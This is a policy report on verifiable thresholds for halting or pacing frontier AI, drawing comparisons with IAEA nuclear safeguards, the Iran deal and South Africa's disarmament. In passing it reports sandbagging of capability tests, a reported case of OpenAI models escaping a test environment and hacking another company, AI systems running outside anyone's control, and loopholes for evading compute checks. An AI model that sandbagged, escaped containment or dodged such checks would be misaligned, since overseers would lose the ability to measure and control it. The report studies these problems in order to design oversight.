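# Verifiable thresholds for halting or reversing frontier AI development

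## What would be halted, and what makes a threshold checkable

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that build such models in the United States, and Chinese developers are some months behind. People have proposed pausing or slowing this work since at least 2023. Their proposals differ a good deal, but most face the same practical problem: a company or country that holds back will want to know whether its rivals are holding back too. To know this, it needs a threshold, which is a defined level of computing power, capability or activity at which an obligation begins. It also needs verification, which is a set of methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rule.

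### From pre-training to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a vast body of text, has it predict what comes next, and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and nobody can tell what its goals are by reading them, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian nonprofit.) An inspector with a complete copy of the weights would still have to run and test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

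Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Developers train it further on worked examples, and by trial and error on tasks whose results a person or program can score. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, note that AI companies then appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. One internal use is research on the next model. Using AI models to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement.

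Running a trained model is called inference. A company releases a model either by selling access and running inference on its own machines, or by publishing the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download. Even when a company only sells access, competitors can copy much of the model's capability by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

Progress through these stages depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing work of training or running a model, or the hardware that does it. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why would-be inspectors start with compute. Frontier training fills large data centres, which outsiders can find. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count and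 withhold, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Algorithms and data, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Better algorithms also raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so capability can still rise under a limit on compute alone.

### Halting, pacing and reversing

A halt stops capability gains, pacing slows them, and reversal removes a capability that developers have already reached. A halt does not have to shut down existing models. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, people would keep using them while governments prohibited large training runs and the research that leads to stronger systems.

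Pacing is the loosest of these words. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it to mean controlling when models above a set capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, and treats a temporary pause as the simplest way to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He means that training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

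The choice between a pause and pacing changes what an inspector has to do. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers, so that any frontier training would be a violation. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. But the inspector would only have to determine whether any frontier training had taken place. Under pacing, the inspector has to judge how much work went into raising capabilities, which is difficult because a lot of research serves both safety and capability.

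Reversal depends mostly on who holds the weights. A company with the only copies can withdraw a model on its own, though it can also switch the model back on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that preventing a model's use becomes very hard once its weights are public. It separates the power to restrict training from the powers to restrict post-training and inference, because rules on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. The money, time, coercion and lost benefit involved in returning to an earlier stage thus depend heavily on when the halt comes. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to police the running of models, using more invasive measures.

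### Four tests of a threshold

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards or pause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions of these thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based. A review of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave one company's pausing policy a score of 25%. The company had clearly promised to stop if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, but it had not tied that promise to a defined threshold that would make the decision unambiguous.

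A rival government would want much more than such a promise. It could rely on a threshold only if outsiders could observe a crossing, the threshold tracked danger, the warning came in time to act on, and the parties found the threshold hard to game.

Physical things are the easiest to observe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among the facts that inspectors could verify now or soon. It also lists the origin of training data and compliance with safety protocols. The list leaves out a model's inner workings because current techniques cannot reliably establish them for another party. Dates on a company's internal calendar are also hard to check. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed a pre-training run, Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody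 outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

A fixed ceiling on training compute, such as the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's team suggests, is practical to check but tracks danger poorly. A frontier run occupies thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and an inspector who knows their number, speed and running time can estimate the operations. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that trend holds, after *t* years a ceiling of C FLOP will allow capabilities that would have taken C × 3^*t* FLOP at the start, which is 9 times the ceiling after two years and 243 times after five. Every party could pass every inspection while the best permitted model grew more capable. To hold the danger constant, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year, until it reached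 the range of ordinary consumer computers. This is a main reason why the MIRI team's agreement also restricts research on algorithms.

How much warning a threshold gives depends partly on where in the development process it applies. A rule that applies only from release can take effect weeks or months after a company has started using the model internally. Capability tests can run earlier, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that many cover tasks far below the level of catastrophe. OpenAI's sample tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, could only determine whether a model stayed in the company's "low" risk category. A model that fails such a test might be slightly above the line or far above it. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's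 language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They conclude that limits should be set well below the suspected danger, which means forgoing some useful and harmless models.

Developers could also game thresholds. One that expects a penalty for high scores could train its model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks, to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. Compute rules also have loopholes. A company that must devote most of its chips to customers could have a friendly customer generate training data and send it back. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers can rent data centres in another jurisdiction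 to get round checks that depend on where chips are.

Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap the risk that each company's operations create, as estimated by independent assessors, because the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for danger. But such estimates are judgements, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and bias would be hard to prove. The share of chips that serve customers is a cruder measure, but violations are much easier to establish.

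### The letter of July 28, 2026

For years, only a small group of governance researchers worked on these questions, until employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* counted more than 1,100 signatures that day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

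The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need the option of more time, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

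They went to the government because, they wrote, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Anthropic had linked the problem to verification in June. Quartz (2026) reported the company's view that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

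Events had also made the subject harder to put off. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and the US government had already begun to hold back some new models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment to CNN, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter was not binding, so it demanded little of the signatories, but the people whom a limit would constrain had now said publicly that the means to impose one did not exist.

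### The main positions

MIRI's governance team makes the most demanding proposal. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an international halt until researchers know how to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safe, even if that takes decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

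Amodei supports pacing, and argued in the September essay that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

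In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as its lead allowed. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

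OpenAI's leaders proposed a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They would keep building smarter AI but limit how far it may surpass people, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the leaders had not specified who would verify the limits.

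Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress are unsure whether automated research will speed up progress much, since compute shortages or diminishing returns could hold it to the current rate. They recommend preparing with steps that would make pacing possible if the fears prove justified and would have few downsides if they prove overblown.

Others reject limits altogether. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in the Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, argues that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. It adds that hackers already use open-weight models, so restraint comes too late. The nuclear count can also be read in the treaty's favor, because four countries in more than half a century is fewer than many people once feared. The point about open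 weights is a sound argument against reversal, since nobody can recall those models, but it doesn't settle whether governments could stop the training of stronger ones.

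## Historical record: verifying nuclear material, and how AI inputs differ

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI borrow from the control of nuclear material, which international inspectors have been checking for more than half a century. The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons under the treaty. The other members promised not to acquire any, and they accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

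### Accounting for nuclear material

Safeguards depend on uranium and plutonium not multiplying or vanishing in storage. Reactors consume uranium and produce plutonium, but engineers can calculate how much. Any material that entered a plant must therefore still be there or have left by an identifiable route.

The state first declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and supplies the design of each plant, including how material flows through it. Inspectors visit each plant to confirm that it matches the design. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays.

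Staff then periodically measure all the material on hand and compare it with the books. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the equation:

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

P_B is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and P_E is the stock that staff measure at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should hold 600 kg. If staff measure only 598 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

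For countable items such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Accounts for powders, liquids and gases never balance exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes, so analysts compare the MUF with the expected error. The glossary puts that error (one standard deviation) at 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants, 1% for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for separate waste stores.

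Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a standard deviation of 1% would be 80 kg, ten times the amount that the IAEA associates with a bomb. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary, from 2001, allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and sets the detection probability at 90% where inspectors want high assurance. With a single annual balance, inspectors could meet both figures only if about 2.9 standard deviations, or 234 kg, were missing. Operators can improve on this by closing the balance more often, but accounting alone would not protect such a plant.

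This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the recordings show that nobody has opened a store, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of its contents. They call this continuity of knowledge. A lost or damaged seal counts as an anomaly that the agency has to resolve.

Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, then count and weigh items, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. They usually check a random selection of items, large enough to give the chosen probability of detection. The agency also matches each shipment with the receiving plant's record, including across borders. The 2022 glossary lists tricks that inspectors should expect: dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another plant for the visit, overstated waste, and small thefts hidden within the measurement error.

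Some of the discrepancy may remain unexplained. If it reaches one "significant quantity", the IAEA treats it as a possible anomaly, though this does not prove that anyone took the material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn each type of material into bomb components.

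| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of U-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

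The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else a bomb needs. Even so, the goals are not especially strict. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish its components weeks before the one-month deadline. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled designer could need less than 8 kg.

A material balance can show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Completeness is still much harder to establish. In Iran, the IAEA eventually concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to a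 structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the material used there remained outside safeguards.

### Why the last steps of enrichment are short

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bomb designers generally want about 90%. Centrifuges raise the U-235 share by spinning uranium gas to separate it into a richer product and poorer leftovers called tails.

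Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For a mass P of product, F of feed and T of tails, with U-235 shares x_P, x_F and x_T, the work is:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Because no U-235 disappears, F = P(x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

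Suppose a state wants 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Starting from natural uranium at 0.711%, it needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218 kg of feed and ends up with 217 kg of tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

The same calculation gives much smaller numbers when the starting material is already more enriched. The last column of the table below assumes 5,060 of Iran's basic IR-1 centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.9 SWU a year.

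| Starting material | Feed per kg of 90% uranium | SWU per kg | SWU for one significant quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 | 1,920 | 5 months |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 | 510 | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 126 | 10 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67% U-235 takes 64% of the work needed to reach 90%. Reaching 20% takes 90% of that work, and reaching 60% takes nearly 98%. Most of the effort goes into removing most of the U-238 at the start, which leaves the centrifuges far less material to process.

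### The 2015 Iran deal

These figures were the basis of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to go from what an agreement permits to what is dangerous, in this case enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

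Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had tonnes of low-enriched uranium, far more than the 740 kg of 3.67% material needed for one significant quantity. At a combined rate of about 9,000 SWU a year, those machines could have done the remaining 1,920 SWU in two and a half months. American officials at the time estimated two to three months.

The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working IR-1s and to 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of what a bomb needs. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. The first part would take about 530 SWU and the rest about 3,890, and since the permitted machines could do roughly 4,550 a year, the total comes to between eleven and twelve months. (This is a simplification. Iran could have saved some work by leaving more U-235 in the tails,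 for instance, or reinstalled machines it had put in storage.)

The limits depended on one another. With 5,060 centrifuges but no cap on the 3.67% stockpile, breakout would have taken five months, and with enough 20% material about six weeks. Inspectors could measure every input to the calculation: the mass of the stockpile, its enrichment and the number of centrifuges. They also monitored uranium mills and the workshops that produced centrifuge parts, which made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant. But the calculation covered only the uranium, not the time needed to build a weapon, and the main limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years.

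The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the enrichment limits. Iran started exceeding them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

### What inspectors can confirm in Iran now

IAEA inspectors can confirm very little about Iran's enriched uranium. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the United States joined the attacks, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran in July that its one-month deadline for verifying highly enriched uranium had already passed. The agency's last estimate of the stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. That is more than ten significant quantities, each roughly the amount needed for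 a nuclear bomb, and about 1,700 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich one such quantity to 90% in a month.

Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites that autumn, but a second war began in February 2026. In June the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that, of Iran's 22 declared facilities, it had recently inspected only those at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or the number of centrifuges. It also did not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

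Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month. By mid-November the agency still could not locate 440.9 kg of more highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged plants until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

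Nobody can now calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence, because the size of its stockpile and the number of its centrifuges are unknown. A limit on AI that relied on a similar calculation would need inspectors to keep their access, since their counts would go out of date soon after they left.

### South Africa's reversal

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to end the programme. In 1990 the government closed the pilot plant that had enriched the uranium, and during 1990 and 1991 technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. In March 1993 De Klerk publicly admitted for the first time that the bombs had existed.

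The inspectors therefore arrived after the dismantling and had to work out whether South Africa had declared all of its uranium. They did this partly by estimating, from years of operating records, how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced, and comparing this with the declared stock. All the U-235 that had gone in as natural uranium should have ended up in the product, the tails or the waste. The figures did not agree at first, but after more work on the records and the leftover material, the agency judged in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

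After de Klerk's announcement, weapons specialists joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) team. They compared the dismantling records with the uranium recovered from the bombs, examined the remaining parts and buildings, and questioned former staff. They also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The government offered access to any site, within reason. But officials had already destroyed much of the technical paperwork, and the IAEA acknowledged that nobody could be certain about the full inventory of such a long-running programme. It did not reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, until around 2010.

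South Africa dismantled its bombs, but the reversal was incomplete because it kept the highly enriched uranium, under safeguards, and its engineers kept their knowledge. A later government that wanted to rebuild the bombs could have skipped most of the enrichment. Inspectors also had unusually good conditions: the government was willing, the arsenal was small, and most of the weapons uranium came from one source, which had left waste they could measure.

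### Chips, weights and algorithms compared with fissile material

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, has no single counterpart in AI. Chips, weights and algorithms each resemble it in some ways and differ in others.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | By mass, with some error | As whole items | Copies have no natural limit | No unit to count |
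| Copying | Impossible | Needs an advanced factory | Quick and nearly free | Quick; people also remember them |
| Physical signature | Radiation and chemical traces | Power and heat when many run together | None that sets them apart from other data | None |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, mostly at low enrichment | The same chips serve customers and train models | The same model can do useful and dangerous work | The same methods serve both |
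| Substitution | Little; a bomb needs some minimum mass | Better algorithms reduce the number needed | Retraining or distillation | Other methods may do as well |
| Effect of destruction | The owner must repeat the enrichment | The owner must buy or build more | Lasting only if no copy survives | Destroying documents leaves the knowledge |

Chips should be easier to verify than uranium in several respects. They can be counted individually, so a chip inventory should balance exactly, as it does for fuel assemblies. An inspector would still have to watch for familiar deceptions, such as dummy chips, chips borrowed from another data centre, and working chips the owner has written off as broken. The supply is also more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between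 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes a bargain like the NPT's, in which only countries that accept oversight could import advanced chips.

Civilian use makes chips harder to verify than uranium. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment, and a power reactor that runs on 4% fuel gives its owner no reason to hold 90% material. No similar measurement distinguishes a civilian chip from a dangerous one. By counting chips, inspectors can work out how much computing a data centre could do but not what it is being used for, as if they could count centrifuges but not check what comes out of them.

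Material accounting cannot track copies of a model's weights. It works for uranium because uranium that has left one place must be in another. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a company's books would still balance after a theft. Inspectors could not repeat the South African reconstruction either, because records of power and chip use might show how much training a company had done but not how many copies of the weights it had made.

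The nuclear regime has never tried to account for knowledge and has not needed to, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs the uranium. The significant quantities in the IAEA glossary are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions, despite two decades of technical progress. Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of chips that a given AI capability requires, so a fixed ceiling on training compute would be badly out of date within a few years if the trend that MIRI's team cites continued. The compute used in the largest training runs has also roughly doubled every six months over a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

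Destruction also affects nuclear material and AI inputs differently. Governments can undo enrichment by mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or slightly enriched uranium, and anyone who wants highly enriched uranium again has to repeat the separative work. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium this way between 1993 and 2013 and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Bombing is less reliable. The strikes of June 2025 damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Destroying chips would likewise delay a developer until it replaced them, while any surviving copy of the weights could run on other machines. If no copy survived, the developer could train the model again, probably more cheaply than the first time.

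### Is enrichment linear?

With the same centrifuges, the time needed to reach weapons-grade uranium falls from fourteen months to ten days as the starting material gets richer, as the enrichment table shows. People who compare enrichment with AI often overlook this when they say that enrichment proceeds at a steady rate while AI progress speeds itself up. They are right that a centrifuge does the same work each day whatever it has already produced, so a second bomb's worth of uranium takes as long as the first from the same starting material.

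For both uranium and AI, a limit set close to the dangerous level leaves little time to react. For uranium, the remaining separative work W shrinks as enrichment rises, while the centrifuges' annual output r stays constant, so the time left is W/r years. In AI, recursive self-improvement may speed up progress. If so, the time left is the integral of 1/r(c) over capability c, from the present level to the dangerous one, where r(c) is the rate of progress and grows with c.

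As an invented example, suppose ten equal steps separate today's models from a dangerous one, the first step takes a year, and each finished step makes the next a fifth shorter. All ten would take about four and a half years, but the last five would take only 1.1. These times depend heavily on the assumed one-fifth reduction, which nobody knows how to measure well. Fist and Khan doubt that automated research would speed progress up much, which means they doubt that this reduction would be large. Two governments that distrust each other can both calculate V(x) and get the same result. They have no equivalent formula for AI, so they would have to argue about the forecast before they could agree on a limit on breakout time.

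The two causes also call for different controls. Uranium at 60% is dangerous because someone could enrich it further, but it is safe as long as inspectors can see that it is still in its sealed containers. A model just below the danger level might be helping to build its successor while it does its ordinary work, so inspectors would have to track what the company used it for as well as where it was.

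### Did the nonproliferation treaty fail?

The Free Beacon article objects to a similar treaty for AI by citing four newer nuclear states: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It argues that states decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on their security. By its account, Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and a treaty did not deter Pakistan or North Korea. It adds that most South Koreans now want their country to have nuclear weapons.

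India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, however, so they had not accepted its limits or given inspectors access to their whole programmes. Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty came into force. North Korea did join, but in 1992, soon after inspections began there, the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy fourteen years before the test, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

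The wider record on proliferation is also better than the objection implies. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined the NPT. Nobody can say how much of this restraint came from the treaty and how much from American protection, and the two probably reinforced each other. A country can more easily forgo nuclear weapons if it has good evidence that its neighbour is doing the same.

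The objection still holds for willingness and enforcement, and it applies to AI with some force. The NPT mainly restricted countries that had no bomb and let the leaders keep theirs, whereas a halt to frontier AI would have to bind the leaders. Inspection also carries risks for the country that accepts it. The Business Times points out that military action against Iran has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information about the location and capacity of computing hardware could reveal other strategic secrets. A government asked to declare its largest data centres would have to consider that it was also giving its rivals a list of targets.

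## Theory: stages of AI development ranked by the cost of going back

AI development passes through recognisable steps, some much harder to undo than others, though it has no single scale like that of uranium enrichment. A company can stop a training run in minutes, but it cannot recall published model weights after thousands of people have copied them.

### Published attempts

The closest thing to a published ranking is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI. It lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily each could be undone. Barnett rates four as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. He rates the other five as almost impossible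 to reverse: algorithmic progress, new ways of building or running AI that need less training compute, and the development, release and autonomous spread of "catastrophically dangerous" models. That label covers models that could do enormous harm themselves, models that could substantially help someone build such a system, and models that someone could modify for either purpose.

Barnett shows which developments make others more likely but doesn't put them in order. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) does describe a sequence. The researchers interviewed expected AI to speed up people's work, then to handle parts of research projects by itself, and finally to run whole research cycles. These stages are ordered by how much AI does without people, not by how hard it would be to go back.

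### Eight stages

The sequence below combines ideas from both works. It is not an agreed standard, and others could reasonably divide the stages differently. Each row describes what it would take to return to the position before that stage.

| Stage | What going back requires | Who must cooperate | Main cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hardware installed | Switching off or removing the chips | Owners; chip makers, to prevent replacement | Idle equipment and lost computing services | Buildings, power use, number of chips |
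| Large run under way | Stopping the run and deleting saved copies | The developer | Compute already spent | Chip activity, with access to the data centre |
| Finished weights held in one place | Deleting every copy | The developer and all staff with access | Retraining, or the lost income | That a known copy is gone, but not that no other exists |
| Model used to build successors | Also discarding the successors and the research | The developer and its researchers | Months of research | Research records, with access inside the company |
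| Access sold and outputs distilled | Ending access and deleting the imitations | Customers, competitors, foreign governments | Disruption to customers | That access has ended; imitations are harder to trace |
| Weights stolen or published | Finding every copy, or policing every chip that could run one | Anyone with a copy; most governments | Intrusive searches and lost uses | Publication, easily; theft, perhaps never |
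| Methods widely known | Nothing can; governments can only restrict chips and further research | All states with chips and researchers | Lasting limits on research and computing | Published papers and researchers' jobs, but not what people know |
| AI systems operating outside anyone's control | Shutting down all the hardware they could use | Possibly every government and network operator | Damage to networks and electronics | Some activity, but not its complete absence |

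The cost of going back rises down the table mainly because more copies exist and more people have to cooperate. At the top, one owner can act alone, and outsiders can see much of what happens. Barnett and colleagues, in their paper on halting AI, rated periodic data-centre inspections as technologically ready but gave a low rating to chips that report their own location. Removing a data centre also delays development for only a limited time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one.

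Training runs are becoming a less obvious marker. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* notes that periodic inspections could miss a short enough run. Compute is also shifting from pre-training to post-training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training would fall from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training would grow from about 5% to 55%. An inspector who looked only for one very large pre-training run could therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

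The difficulty of going back probably rises most when training finishes. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so authorities that wanted to prevent its use would have to watch far smaller installations. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions, so a model "held in one place" is usually many copies held by one company. That company might delete everything and still fail to convince a rival, since nobody has a reliable way to prove that all copies of a model's weights are gone.

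If the model has been helping to build its successor, deleting the model leaves behind the code, the experimental results and perhaps the successor itself. Outsiders might also find out late that AI development has reached this stage. Many of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies to keep their most capable models internal.

Selling access lets people the developer doesn't control use the model. The developer can cut off its customers in a day, but competitors keep whatever they have copied. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs reject that account of their progress.

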